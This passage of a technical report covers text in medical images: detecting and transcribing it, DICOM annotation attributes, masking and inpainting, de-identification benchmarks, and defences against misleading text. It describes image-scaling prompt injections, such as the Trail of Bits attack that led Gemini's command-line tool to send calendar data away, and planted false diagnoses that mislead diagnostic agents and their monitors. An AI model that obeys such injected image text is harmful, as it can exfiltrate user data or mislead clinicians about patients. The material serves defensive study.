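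A pathologist's handwriting on a slide is often easy to detect but hard to transcribe, and even a perfectly transcribed label may belong to another patient. DICOM's rules for removing patient details state that deciding whether text is identifying information or something else "may be non-trivial". That decision only classifies the text, and checking whether a label is true also requires information from outside the image.

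### How a text detector works

CRAFT is a widely used text detector from the South Korean internet company Naver. *Character Region Awareness for Text Detection* (Baek, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes how it finds words.

1. A neural network gives every pixel two scores. The region score is the probability that the pixel is the centre of a character, and the affinity score is the probability that it is the centre of the space between two neighbouring characters.
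2. Software marks each pixel whose region score exceeds a threshold τ_r or whose affinity score exceeds a threshold τ_a.
3. It joins marked pixels that touch into groups. The affinity score bridges the gaps between letters, so "L" and "T" become one word.
4. It draws the smallest rectangle, tilted if necessary, around each group.

Training such a network requires pictures with every letter marked, and few exist. The researchers started with synthetic pictures, in which the position of each letter is known. For real photographs, where people had marked only whole words, they used a half-trained version of the network to split the words into letters. They weighted each result by how closely the number of letters found matched the word's actual length, so a seven-letter word split into six letters counted 6/7 as much as one split into seven.

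On a benchmark of photographs taken to show text, CRAFT found 93.1% of the words (its recall), and 97.4% of its boxes were correct (its precision). When the text was only incidentally in view, recall fell to 84.3% and precision to 89.8%. On a set with nine languages, recall was 68.2% and precision was 80.6%. None of these benchmarks consists of medical images. A ruler beside a mole or a row of surgical clips might resemble letters, and pale letters on a speckled ultrasound frame look very different from a shop sign. A hospital would therefore have to measure recall and precision on its own images.

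Both figures also depend on the thresholds. If the hospital lowers them, the detector finds fainter letters but also marks more edges and textures. A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate at the same thresholds, since a program that flags every image catches 100% of those with text. To measure both, the hospital can run the detector on images known to contain no text, choose thresholds that flag an acceptable share of them, such as 5%, and then use the same thresholds to measure how many images with text it catches.

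### Transcribing the text

A recogniser transcribes the text that the detector finds. *Character Region Attention For Text Spotting* (2020) combines the two in one system. Its detector is a modified CRAFT that also estimates the direction of the text, so that boxes can follow tilted lines. A second network then predicts the characters in each box, using the detector's information on where they are. Text that the detector misses never reaches the recogniser, so if the detection threshold is too high, text can go both unflagged and untranscribed.

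A hospital could skip both steps and ask a VLM to transcribe the image. On clean documents this works at least as well as conventional OCR, but VLMs tend to correct what they read. Lee, Mohta and colleagues at Amazon tested this with 1,706 documents in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* They altered some of the longer words by replacing the letters at random, shuffling the inner letters, or swapping letters for similar-looking ones. They then turned the pages into images and told each model to convert them to text without adding anything. The table gives results for scientific papers from arXiv, with about 12% of the words altered. The word score (F1) combines precision and recall for individual words.

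| Program | Type | Word score, unaltered | Drop with similar-looking letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | Conventional OCR | 89.0 | 0.2 |
| GLM-OCR | VLM specialised in OCR | 91.7 | 1.6 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | VLM specialised in OCR | 89.7 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek-OCR 2 | VLM specialised in OCR | 90.0 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | General VLM | 92.6 | 12.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | General VLM | 90.7 | 14.2 |

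When Qwen3-VL-235B got one of these altered words wrong, it gave the correctly spelled original 80% of the time. With random letters, which leave nothing to guess from, it did so in less than 1% of its errors. The larger model corrected altered words more often than the smaller one, so this tendency may not disappear as models improve.

A checking program needs the text exactly as it appears in the image. If a VLM changes the surname "Smyth" on a frame to the more common "Smith", a comparison with the patient's record could fail for the right patient or succeed for the wrong one. A VLM is also vulnerable to instructions in the text it transcribes, as were the supervising models that mostly failed in the oncology study.

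Conventional OCR transcribes text literally, so if a diagnosis on an image contains a typing error, the transcript will too, and a search for the exact word will miss the diagnosis. The VLM that later interprets the image may well recognize the misspelled word anyway. A search for diagnostic terms therefore has to allow for misspellings, while the stored transcript should keep them.

Lee and colleagues used English documents with dark print on a white page. Their results are weak evidence of how well Tesseract would read handwriting or grey letters over tissue, where it could fail to produce any usable text. Keeping the detector's boxes as well as the transcript partly solves this, because a box with no readable content can still be sent to a person to check.

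### The Burned In Annotation attribute as a first screen

Macdonald, Morgan and colleagues (2024) describe OCR models as very time-consuming at the volume of a typical research study, so they cleaned the headers of all images but took a targeted approach to the pixels. The obvious way to choose targets is to check DICOM's Burned In Annotation attribute, which takes almost no time.

The attribute concerns only text that identifies the patient and the date. DICOM states that if the attribute is missing, the image may or may not contain burned-in text. DICOM's de-identification rules also require software to set the attribute to NO after removing identifying text from an image. An image can therefore be correctly marked NO after somebody blacks out the name and date, even if it still has a diagnosis typed across the middle.

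There is little evidence on how often the attribute is wrong, since the complaint about it in the wrist X-ray dataset concerned one hospital's files. A hospital could check its own files by having someone look at a few hundred images from each scanner and compare what they see with the attribute. A text detector alone would not be enough, because it finds all text and the attribute covers only identifying text.

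Even a perfectly maintained attribute could not show that an image contains no text. Someone who adds a false sentence to a scan has no reason to change the header, and even a correct NO allows for clinical text. The detector should therefore check the pixels whether the value is YES, NO or missing. The attribute is more useful for checking the detector. If the value is YES and the detector finds nothing, one of them is wrong, and a person should look at the image.

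Choosing which images to check by type is a similar shortcut with a similar flaw. DICOM notes that CT images do not normally contain burned-in text, whereas ultrasound images routinely do. A research group removing names can reasonably concentrate on ultrasound, but a hospital that did the same for security would leave CT unchecked, where false text is less expected. The hospital would do better to run a text detector on every image bound for the model and save the slower transcription for images where the detector finds text.

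### Scanning what the model will receive

One DICOM file can produce several different pictures, and text may be visible in only some of them. The gateway should therefore finish every conversion first, then scan the exact file it will send. For instance, a scan of the stored pixels would miss overlay text, but if the converter then drew that text into the PNG, the model would receive it.

Text that is invisible in one CT display window may be visible in another. If an agent can request a slice again in a different window, the new image must be checked separately for text.

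Video requires more scanning than still images, because a caption in a single frame was enough to lower accuracy in the surgical tests. CRAFT processed 8.6 images per second in its developers' tests. At that rate, the roughly 750 frames of one surgical clip would take about 87 seconds, though current hardware should be faster. A hospital can also reduce the work by choosing the frames itself and scanning only those it sends, but if the provider's software chooses, the hospital has to scan them all.

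Detecting faint text may require an extra copy of the image with stronger contrast. Suppose some letters are three grey levels brighter than their background, on a scale of 256. If software stretches a range of 16 levels over the whole scale, the difference grows to about 50 levels, and a detector can find the letters far more easily. Stretching also amplifies noise and causes more false alarms. If the background is dark in one corner and bright in another, one stretched range will not cover the whole image, and the software has to adjust contrast region by region or make several copies.

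The scan also has to cover more than one size. Suppose a photograph 3,000 pixels wide has letters 20 pixels tall. If a tool reduces the whole photograph to a width of 224 pixels, the letters shrink to 1.5 pixels and become unreadable. If the tool first crops a region 500 pixels wide around the mole and then reduces the crop to 224 pixels, the letters are 9 pixels tall and readable. A scan of the reduced whole image would miss this text. Scanning at full resolution guards against this, because any later crop can contain only what was in the original.

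### Text that appears when an image shrinks

Shrinking an image can also make text appear, so checking only the full-resolution version is not enough. Software calculates each pixel of the smaller image from a group of pixels in the larger one, and detail that looks like texture at full size can combine into letters. Neither a clinician nor a detector would find these letters in the original.

*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), a report from the security company Trail of Bits, demonstrated an image-scaling attack on products including Gemini's command-line tool, web page and programming interface, Google's Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and the agent service Genspark. In the command-line tool, a harmless-looking image caused the system to send data from the user's calendar to an outside address, though this required a setting that approved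 every tool call automatically. Vertex AI Studio made the attack harder to notice because it displayed the full-size image while the model received the reduced one.

The company advises developers to limit the dimensions of uploads instead of scaling images down. If they must scale, they should show the user what the model will receive. The company considers looking for a safer scaling method a weak defence, since many methods are open to the attack. Its strongest recommendation is that text in an image should not be able to start a sensitive action without the user's explicit confirmation. The policies on tool calls in the previous section serve the same purpose.

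*Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly how much the reduction matters. The researchers gave four commercial models 300 images at 512 by 512 pixels and again after reduction. They counted an image as a success if the model recovered the hidden text only from the smaller version. The average success rate was 58.8% at 64 by 64 pixels, 17.7% at 128, 6.9% at 224 and 5.6% at 336. Hardly anyone would submit a scan at 64 pixels, so these images pose little danger to a hospital. But the researchers had optimised them for 64 pixels, so the decline doesn't show that images made for a larger size would fail too. Trail of Bits attacked ordinary services with their normal settings.

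Zhao and colleagues also tested defences on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Blurring, JPEG compression and similar treatments barely changed the attack's success rate, which was 68% without them and between 67% and 69% with them. Their detector, ScaleGuard, reads the text in the 512-pixel image and in nine reduced copies (three sizes, each made with three scaling methods). It rejects the image if text that is absent at full size appears consistently in the copies. On 70 test images, it lowered the success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%. When the researchers adapted the attack to the detector, ScaleGuard still lowered the rate on 40 further images from 42.5% to 15.0%.

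ScaleGuard rejected none of the 70 matching clean images, but none of these images was medical. With so few images, the true rate of false rejections could still be about 4%. Small labels on an ultrasound frame could blur into different letters at low resolution and look like new text. The method also needs ten readings per image, and the researchers did not report how long these take.

If a hospital controls its gateway, it can more simply reduce the image to a size within the provider's published limits, scan the result, and send that file. The provider then has little reason to rescale it, so the hospital does not have to guess which of nine copies resembles the model's input. The model's software may still adjust the dimensions slightly to fit its patches. Including the full-resolution scan, this requires two scans per image, plus scans of any contrast-enhanced copies.

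### Text on a skin lesion, before and after cropping

The effect of text size is clearest in *Coupled or Independent?*, which tested an agent that sorts skin photographs into cancer and non-cancer. The agent produces two answers, one from each of its channels. The tool channel outlines the lesion, retrieves the five most similar images from a pool of 1,609, and takes their majority diagnosis. The search uses BiomedCLIP, an encoder that turns pictures and text into lists of numbers so that related ones lie close together. The reasoning channel is a VLM that gives the final answer based on the photograph and the retrieved cases.

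The researchers used 344 photographs of 206 patients from a Brazilian collection and ran the agent with two small VLMs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the medically trained LLaVA-Med-7B. They overlaid each lesion with faint text that contradicted its true class. In one setup, the tool channel reduced the whole photograph to the encoder's input size before searching for similar cases. In the other, it cropped the photograph to the lesion first. In the paper's example, the text was 2.6 pixels tall at the encoder's input with the whole image and 9.1 with the crop.

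To find how large text must be to influence the encoder, the researchers measured how far it moved the image's list of numbers towards the meaning of the words, compared with unrelated phrases of similar length. The effect rose sharply between 6 and 10 pixels of height and then levelled off. At 8 pixels it was about 77% of its value at 20 pixels, and below 6 pixels it was indistinguishable from the effect of the unrelated phrases. Text of the same size and contrast but without diagnostic content had no detectable effect of this kind, and neither did blur or compression. The effect therefore came from the meaning of the words, not from their covering part of the lesion.

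These heights come from three encoders that each receive a small image. A large VLM that accepts bigger images may have a different limit, so a hospital should not assume 6 pixels is a safe size for every model. It can run the same kind of test on its own model by adding text of several heights to images with known answers.

Cropping made the tool channel much more vulnerable to misleading text. When the text denied cancer, the share of non-cancer cases among the five retrieved images rose by 37 percentage points with cropping and by 10 without. An evaluation on clean photographs alone would not have revealed this difference, because the two orders had almost the same balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on cancers and on non-cancers) on them, 77.2% and 76.6%. With the text present, balanced accuracy fell to 24.7% and 27.0%. The balanced accuracy of the VLM without tools fell from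 74.1% to 38.4%, so the agent was slightly better on clean images and clearly worse on manipulated ones.

Text in the margin of the photograph did far less damage. Cropping cut it off, and shrinking the whole image made it too small to read. Both channels were wrong in at most 9% of cases with either order. A hospital that tested its pipeline only with text in the corners could wrongly conclude that cropping solves the problem.

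### Why two wrong answers look like confirmation

A natural safeguard for such an agent is to compare the two channels and call a person when they disagree. When there are only two possible answers, this check cannot detect cases where both channels are wrong, because they must then give the same answer. For example, if the lesion is cancer and both channels are wrong, both output "non-cancer" and there is no alarm.

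Let a be the share of cases in which exactly one channel is wrong and b the share in which both are. The comparison catches every case in a and none in b, so the largest share of faulty cases it can catch is

a / (a + b).

With cropping, both channels were wrong in 55% of all cases and 71% of faulty ones, so comparing them could catch at most 29% of faulty cases. Without cropping, both were wrong in 35% of all cases and 43% of faulty ones, so the comparison could catch at most 57% of faulty cases. The table shows these shares as approximate numbers per 100 photographs.

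| Outcome with text on the lesion | Cropped first | Whole image |
|---|---|---|
| Both channels right | 23 | 19 |
| One wrong, so they disagree | 22 | 46 |
| Both wrong, so they agree | 55 | 35 |

Cropping moved errors from the row where a comparison can find them to the row where it can't, without increasing the number of photographs with at least one error. This happened partly because the VLM receives the cases the tool channel has retrieved, so a search that goes wrong gives the VLM misleading evidence. When the researchers removed the retrieved cases from the VLM's input, joint errors with cropping fell from 55% to 38% of all photographs. The remaining joint errors are consistent with the simpler explanation that both channels receive the same picture.

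The result also held at a second hospital. On 309 photographs from an Argentinian collection, both channels were wrong in 49% of cases with cropping and 31% without. Both collections contain only clinical skin photographs, and pathologists confirmed by biopsy only 58.4% of the diagnoses in the Brazilian collection. The proportions could be quite different for X-rays, but the formula applies to any pair of yes-or-no answers.

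The limit applies only when the answers being compared have two options. If each channel gave one of six diagnoses, two wrong answers could differ and raise an alarm. The researchers suggest this but did not test it. It might help less against text that names a specific disease, because that text could push both channels towards the same wrong diagnosis.

They tested a check that added three simple measurements of the image, including a rough score for text, to the comparison. It caught 37% of faulty cases with cropping and 61% without, slightly more than the comparison could catch alone. It flagged only 11% of the cases where both channels were wrong. When the check flagged a case, the agent tried again without retrieved cases and gave no answer if the results were unstable. Without cropping, this lowered the share of stable wrong answers from 38% to 16%, and the agent still answered 82%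 of cases. With cropping, the share fell only from 44% to 40%.

CRAFT did much better. At full resolution, with a setting that flagged 5% of clean photographs, it caught 83% of those with added text. With cropping, it also caught 87% of the cases in which both channels were wrong. It uses the same pixels as the two channels but detects letters and does not diagnose, so the text that misleads the channels triggers it. It would not help if somebody had edited the lesion itself. It also missed 17% of the manipulated photographs, or about 58 of the 344, which is too many for a hospital to treat a negative scan as proof that an image contains no text.

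### Skin photographs and ultrasound frames

An alarm from the same detector would give a hospital almost no information about whether an ultrasound frame had been manipulated, because nearly every ultrasound frame has text. An alarm is informative to the extent that it occurs more often on manipulated images than on ordinary ones. The detector flagged 83% of skin photographs with added text and 5% of those without, so an alarm was about 17 times as likely on a photograph with added text. If a detector flagged 99% of manipulated ultrasound frames and 97% of ordinary ones, an alarm would be only 1.02 times as likely on a manipulated frame.

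Raising the threshold would not solve this, because it would exclude faint text before the scanner's own labels, which are usually large and bright. Faint text is also the text staff are most likely to overlook.

| Image | Legitimate text | Use of a "text present" alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Skin photograph | Uncommon, apart from rulers and stickers | High |
| CT slice | Not normally in the pixels | High, if the converter leaves out overlay text |
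| Pathology slide | Readable notes on roughly 12% of slides in the German survey | Moderate, because many alarms will concern genuine notes |
| Ultrasound frame | On nearly every frame | Close to none |

In ultrasound images, it is useful to flag text that appears in unexpected places. Each scanner model puts its settings and patient details in fixed places, so a text box in the middle of the tissue stands out. Sonographers also type notes about scars and painful areas there, so position alone is not enough to judge the text. The software also has to transcribe it and compare it with something independent, such as the side of the body in the physician's order.

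This requires much more accurate transcription than detecting text on a skin photograph does. Misreading one letter can turn "L" into "R", and a recogniser that gets 99% of characters right will make one mistake on average in a frame with 100 characters. A false note with normal wording in a normal place, such as one giving the wrong distance from the nipple, would pass all of these checks unless the hospital has the correct value on record.

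## Removing or masking text without losing clinical information

Sanitisation means changing an input so that unwanted content does not reach the model. A hospital that finds text on an image can crop it off, cover it, paint over it or reject the image. Any method that removes a false diagnosis can also remove the letter that marks which knee is shown, so it makes sense to start with the method that changes the image least and go further only if unwanted text remains.

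Most evidence on these methods comes from de-identification, because hospitals and archives have long had to remove patients' names from images before sharing them.

### Rendering without overlays

Software that converts a DICOM file to PNG can leave out overlay planes and any text stored in a presentation state. This changes no pixel values, and the original file keeps the annotations for anyone who needs them. According to DICOM's de-identification rules, removing all of these layers may be more practical than deciding which ones identify the patient.

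This method does not remove burned-in text. It can also remove useful annotations, such as a radiologist's arrow pointing at the spot the physician is asking about.

Converting a DICOM image to PNG can also uncover a burned-in name that the sender hid under an overlay or a shutter, which is an instruction to the viewer to blank out part of the image. The DICOM standard does not accept this kind of covering as de-identification because the receiving system may ignore it. The standard requires software to black out the stored pixels. A converter that leaves out overlays exposes any name hidden under one, so the text detector has to check the finished PNG.

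### Cropping to the scan region

An ultrasound scanner shows the tissue as a fan or rectangle and puts most of its text around the edge. Cropping to the tissue removes the name, logo and machine settings without any need to transcribe them. Pechlivanis, Didaskalou and colleagues, in *Preparing Ultrasound Imaging Data for Artificial Intelligence Tasks*, list extracting the diagnostically relevant region among the main challenges in preparing such images.

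A rectangular crop around a fan-shaped ultrasound image still includes the corners outside the fan, where text can remain. NA-MIC's *SlicerUltrasound DICOM Anonymizer* instead applies a mask template matched to the probe type, which the user specifies as curvilinear or phased array. Three US hospitals have used the tool on more than 1,000 patient examinations, which shows that it is practical but not how often text remains after masking.

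Cropping does not remove text on the tissue itself, such as a false sentence typed across a lesion. It can also make that text easier for the model to read, as it did with the skin photographs in *Coupled or Independent?*. On a breast ultrasound frame, cropping can remove the depth scale and the labels for the side, the position on the breast and the distance from the nipple.

### Masking fixed areas by device

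Scanners of the same model usually put patient details in the same places, so software can mask those places without searching for text. The Clinical Trial Processor (CTP), a free program from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), works this way. Its script pairs a "signature", a set of conditions on the image header, with a list of rectangles to blank. In an example from pydicom, a project that develops DICOM software in Python, CTP blanks two rectangles, one in the top left corner, if the image is a CT, the manufacturer's name contains "manufacturer1" and the model name contains "modelA".

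The method is fast and removes faint or handwritten text in those rectangles as reliably as clear text. But it depends on the header and can fail without anyone noticing. When a user reported that the top of an image had not been blanked, Perry (2018) replied that either the image had not matched the signature or CTP had skipped it because it was compressed. He suggested switching on a log that records which signature matched. A hospital that uses templates should therefore hold back any image that matches none of them.

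Templates also need upkeep. *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* warns that predefined locations may not cover every manufacturer and model. Its example is a date and time burned into a chest X-ray, which staff may not expect and can easily miss because the text is faint. *Image modifications*, the manual for Karnak, a program that de-identifies images in transit, describes masks that an administrator sets for each station name, the label of an individual machine. These masks are more precise than a template for a whole model range, but somebody has to maintain them for every scanner.

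An attacker can bypass a fixed mask by placing text outside its rectangles. The mask also blanks those rectangles whether or not they contain text, so it erases any tissue shown there if a software update or a different zoom setting shifts the image.

### Masking detected text

Software must find text before it can mask it wherever it occurs. According to *Exploring AI-Based System Design for Pixel-Level Protected Health Information Detection*, current tools commonly combine a vision component, which turns burned-in text into characters, with a language component, which checks whether those characters identify the patient. Microsoft's *Presidio Image Redactor*, which is free, transcribes text with Tesseract by default and can cover identifying text with boxes in either a contrasting colour or the background colour. It can also return the boxes' coordinates, which a hospital should keep so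 that clinicians can see what the software covered.

Microsoft describes the package as "still in beta and not production ready". Wilson, a data scientist at Microsoft, adds that the developers tested the DICOM version on a small dataset because few public images contain burned-in identifiers.

The DICOM standard includes an option called Clean Pixel Data, which requires software to remove identifying text from the pixels by any method. According to the standard, a person may have to help or approve the result. Removing all text also complies, although the standard notes that this may lose useful information such as manual graphic annotations. Software can de-identify the header without using this option. RSNA's *Covid 19 Deidentification Protocol*, for example, states that its program does not implement Clean Pixel Data. An imported file marked as de-identified may therefore still have any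 amount of text in its pixels.

In *Towards Selection of Large Multimodal Models as Engines*, Truong, Jimenez Perez and colleagues (2025) tested how well current models find identifiers in two public datasets. RadPHI-test has 1,000 radiological images with artificial text in varied fonts, sizes, positions and contrasts, including 1,550 identifiers. Their MIDI set has 550 images on which a standard viewer drew header details, including 1,428 identifiers. In every run, a detector located the text. Then either a VLM or EasyOCR, a conventional OCR program, transcribed it, and the VLM decided which pieces were identifiers. The table shows recall, the share of identifiers that the system recognised and matched to the right place.

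| VLM | RadPHI-test, EasyOCR transcribes | RadPHI-test, VLM transcribes | MIDI, EasyOCR transcribes | MIDI, VLM transcribes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.985 | 0.977 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.967 | 0.972 | 0.988 | 0.985 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.858 | 0.843 |

A recall of 0.985 on the MIDI set still leaves about 21 identifiers on the images. In a preliminary test, EasyOCR transcribed text with a word error rate of 29%, compared with 3% for GPT-4o, but the choice between them changed recall by one percentage point or less, probably because a misspelt name can still be recognised as a name.

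GPT-4o and Gemini struggled with text smaller than 12 pixels. One date, 20160730, was read as 28168730, and such errors could lead the system to treat a date as a harmless study number. Failed API calls caused other omissions. Qwen confused study numbers with patient numbers and flagged empty placeholders such as "PATIENT NAME". On the MIDI set, its precision was only 0.72 to 0.75, so 25% to 28% of what it flagged was not an identifier.

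### The MIDI-B benchmark

A de-identification method can score well overall and still perform poorly on pixels. *Medical Image De-Identification Benchmark Challenge* (Pei, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) reports on MIDI-B, a competition that the US National Cancer Institute ran with two partners in 2024. The organisers inserted artificial identifiers into real, already de-identified images. Ten teams completed the final test on 29,660 files from 322 patients, scoring between 97.91% and 99.93%.

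The score was the share of required actions that a team carried out correctly. Nearly all of the 581,265 actions were on headers, and only 15 involved hiding text in pixels. A team that failed all 15 would have lost less than 0.003 percentage points. The overall winner failed 11 of them. Four teams hid all the text, but only one of these also passed every check that pixels were otherwise unchanged. The worst team failed 864 of those 29,471 checks.

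Pei and colleagues show examples of both kinds of error. In one image, the software masked the patient's last name but left the first name visible. In another, it removed "SEMI-UPRIGHT", which described the patient's position. Position matters on a chest X-ray because fluid and air collect in different places depending on whether the patient is sitting up or lying down. In a third image, false detections altered the anatomy shown.

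With only 15 cases, the benchmark cannot rank the teams on this task, as Pei and colleagues note. *Image deidentification in the XNAT ecosystem* (2025), which describes tools that took part, reports their overall performance as 99.81% but calls better removal of burned-in identifiers the most pressing open problem. Human inspection is the traditional safeguard. Curators at TCIA, the cancer image archive that supplied the original MIDI-B images, inspect each image, which would be hard to do for a hospital's daily workload.

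### Why these scores do not carry over to hostile text

A tool that perfectly removed identifiers would still leave a false diagnosis written on the image. "No tumour seen" contains no name, number or date, so the tool would classify it as harmless and keep it. In MIDI-B, removing it would have counted as an error, as removing "SEMI-UPRIGHT" did.

Identifiers are also easier to find than text planted by an attacker. The header contains the patient's name and number, so the software can often search for those strings. Karnak's automatic mode, for instance, sends a set of sensitive header values to the OCR service along with the image. Identifiers also tend to appear in predictable places and in legible type, because they were put there for staff to read. An attacker's false statements are not listed in any header, and the attacker can choose their position, size and contrast to avoid detection.

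Masking half of a patient's name at least makes the image harder to trace, but masking only the first word of "No tumour seen" reverses the meaning. Recall for individual words is therefore a poor measure of safety against false text. A better measure is the share of images with no misleading fragment left.

A hospital could keep the first step of these pipelines, which locates text before anything classifies it, and change the rule for what to remove. *Vision Language Model Helps Private Information De-Identification in Vision Data* (2026) presents VisShield, a system built around a VLM trained to find private text according to a definition the user supplies. In principle, that definition could be "any statement about a diagnosis", but the system would then remove true diagnoses as well as false ones, and the VLM would have to read text that may have been written to mislead it.

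The opposite rule is to remove all text except a short list of expected items, such as "L" and "R". Software then doesn't have to recognise every possible false statement. But the listed items stay on the image unchecked, so a wrong side marker gets through, and the rule also removes any useful note that isn't on the list.

### Filling the gaps with generated pixels

There is no agreed way to fill the area where text has been masked. When Barlow (2025), in *Pixel anonymization*, asked an online DICOM forum what to put there, David Clunie of PixelMed Publishing replied that he knew of no standard. Black is the usual choice, but it adds sharp edges that are not part of the patient's anatomy and could affect a model's output.

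Kline, Gaonkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Redaction to Restoration*, tried to restore the tissue instead. They added artificial names, addresses and labels to 29,876 images, including CT, MRI, ultrasound and X-ray. Their software then searched for all text, saved what it found in a separate file and set the pixels in the box around each piece of text to zero. The masks had a mean recall of 0.939 and a mean precision of 0.854, so on average they missed about 6% of what they should have covered, and about 15% of the masked area should have been left visible.

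The Telea method, one of two compared for filling the boxes, works inward from the edge and gives each missing pixel a weighted average of the known pixels within a radius of three pixels. In a box 20 pixels tall, the middle is about 10 pixels from any real tissue, so it is filled with averages of earlier averages. The result is smooth, and a small calcification that was under the text will not reappear.

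The other method used Stable Diffusion 2, a general image generator that the researchers did not train further on medical images. It fills the masked area with new texture that fits the surroundings. Everything outside the mask came from the input image, so the generator could not alter it. However, the researchers first resized every image to 512 by 512 pixels, which would halve the horizontal resolution of a 1,024 by 768 pixel ultrasound frame. A hospital would do better to paste only the filled patch back into the full-size frame.

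To test whether filling caused harm, Kline and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the type of scan, such as CT or ultrasound. Its precision and recall were at least 0.998 with every method. This is weak evidence for clinical use, because a CT slice is still recognizable as CT after a nodule has been painted out. A test of diagnosis would compare the model's answers before and after filling on images with known findings, some of them next to or under the text. The paper cites a result that suggests caution. When software removed faces from head and neck CT scans to protect privacy, automatic outlining of organs near the removed areas became measurably worse.

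Unlike a black box, a realistic fill hides the fact that information is missing, which is a disadvantage for diagnosis. If the generator fills a gap with healthy-looking lung, neither the model nor the radiologist can distinguish that area from real image data. An image with generated pixels therefore needs a visible note of where they are, and no finding should depend on those areas.

### Side markers, calipers and scales

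The trade-off is clearest with markings that are part of the examination. A tool that removes all text would erase many of these markings, while one that removes only identifiers would keep most of them but also keep any false diagnosis written on the image.

A left or right marker on an X-ray is often a metal letter that the radiographer places in the beam. *Report of the Medical Image De-Identification (MIDI) Task Group* (2023) distinguishes these objects from burned-in text but says they need similar treatment. In a chest X-ray, the heart's position usually shows which side is which. A knee X-ray may have no such clue, and once the letter is removed, nothing in the image shows whether software has flipped it. A model asked about the left knee could then describe the right one.

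Calipers are the small crosses a sonographer places at the edges of a lesion to measure it. An OCR program may mistake a cross for a plus sign or the letter "t" and mask it, covering the border of the lesion, which is often what the physician needs to see. Leaving the crosses in place is also a problem, because they indicate to the model that someone considered the spot worth measuring. The best solution is to save a second frame without calipers at the scanner, since software cannot later recover what was under them.

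A scale bar becomes useless if software removes its number and keeps the line. If a bar labelled "10 mm" is 100 pixels long, a lesion 150 pixels wide measures 15 mm. Without the number, the model could only guess the lesion's size. The gateway could take the pixel size of 0.1 mm from the DICOM header, but if it then halves the image's width and height, each pixel represents 0.2 mm, and the original value would give a lesion size of 7.5 mm. A labelled bar avoids this error because it shrinks along with the lesion, which is a good reason to keep it.

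On a scanned electrocardiogram (ECG), the calibration text gives the paper speed and the height that represents one millivolt. If two heartbeats are 20 mm apart at the common speed of 25 mm per second, the interval is 0.8 seconds and the heart rate is 75 beats per minute. At 50 mm per second, the same distance means 150 beats per minute. If software masks the speed on this second recording, a model that assumes 25 mm per second would report a normal rate for a patient whose heart is racing. Masking the amplification could cause a similar error in voltage, because the height of the waves doubles or halves with that setting.

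Text that crosses a lesion is the hardest case, because no option preserves all the clinical information. A band of text 20 pixels tall through the middle of a round lesion 100 pixels across covers about a quarter of its area. Masking the whole band also hides the tissue visible between the letters. Masking only the strokes would save some of that tissue, but the shape of the mask could still spell the word. If the text is suspicious and the lesion matters, the hospital needs the original image or a new one.

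### Rejecting the image

Rejecting an image keeps both its text and the anatomy it shows from the model. This loses no anatomy if the file was never a picture of the patient, such as a table of radiation doses saved as an image. For other images, CTP can quarantine files that fail its tests so that a person can look at them before anyone decides whether to reject them.

Rejecting images that contain text disrupts care more when ordinary images often contain it. Suppose 10 of 10,000 skin photographs were manipulated, and a hospital used the detector that caught 83% of manipulated photographs and flagged 5% of clean ones. The hospital would reject about 8 manipulated photographs and 500 clean ones. The same rule would reject almost all ultrasound images, because they nearly always contain text. Rejection also gives an attacker a simple way to cause delay, since any visible word would be enough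 to stop an image. A delay is usually less harmful than a wrong diagnosis, provided that a radiologist reviews the rejected image.

### Models that ignore text

All these methods change the image. Another option is to keep the image as it is and make the model worse at reading text instead. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff et al., 2025) does this with CLIP, a family of encoders trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP classifies a picture by summarising it in a single "class token" and comparing that token with descriptions such as "a malignant lesion". A word written on the picture can therefore shift the classification towards the word's meaning.

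To find the attention heads responsible, the researchers added text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs and gave each head a score:

T = sum over all photographs of (attention to patches with text ÷ attention to all patches).

They ranked the heads by this score and switched them off one at a time, starting with the highest. A head stayed off only if this improved accuracy on pictures with false labels. They stopped when accuracy on ordinary pictures would have fallen by one percentage point or when ten heads in a row had brought no improvement. A switched-off head no longer contributed to the class token, but the rest of the model did not change. Switching off between 4.5% and 10.1% of the heads was enough, and the model needed no retraining.

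This raised accuracy on a set of everyday photographs with false labels by up to 22.06 percentage points, from 46.70% to 68.76% in one of the larger encoders. Accuracy on the unlabelled photographs fell by less than one point.

The researchers also tested WhyLesionCLIP, a version of CLIP for skin lesions. The table gives its accuracy in percent on four sets of photographs.

| Photographs | Clean | With false label | With false label, heads off | Clean, heads off |
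|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019 | 77.8 | 55.2 | 70.9 | 77.5 |
| Melanoma | 84.1 | 62.1 | 81.4 | 84.4 |
| BCN20k | 32.0 | 19.7 | 26.5 | 32.5 |
| HAM10k | 35.7 | 19.5 | 24.4 | 40.2 |

The defence restored 88% of the lost accuracy on the Melanoma set but only 31% on HAM10k. The researchers chose the heads using ISIC2019, so the result on that set is the least independent of the four. On clean images, the model lost almost no accuracy and sometimes improved.

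On everyday photographs, blurring the text worked better than switching off attention heads. Hufe and colleagues located text with an OCR program and blurred the boxes it found. When the photographs carried false labels, blurring gave higher accuracy on all five encoders tested, ranging from 68.5% to 80.8%, compared with 66.8% to 78.6% for switching off heads. It changed accuracy on unlabelled photographs by no more than 0.3 points. These results are encouraging for masking, but a dog is still recognisable with a blurred patch on its side, whereas the patch may completely cover a small melanoma. Blurring also has to run on every image, while the heads need switching off only once.

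It is unclear how well the defence would work against someone trying to defeat it. The researchers say they could not test attacks designed against it, because such tests normally use gradient-based optimisation, which typographic attacks do not allow. But an attacker with a copy of the model could work without gradients, by trying many wordings, fonts and positions and keeping whichever worked.

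Switching off a model's text heads is meant to reduce its ability to read. Accuracy on a word-recognition test fell by 8 to 30 percentage points, and Hufe and colleagues advise against using the modified models where reading text is useful. That rules them out for referral letters, and probably for ultrasound frames whose labels the model needs. A CLIP model for X-rays encoded text more strongly than the skin model did, which the researchers suggest may be due to the "R" markers in its training images. Switching off its text heads could make it less able to tell which side of the body is which.

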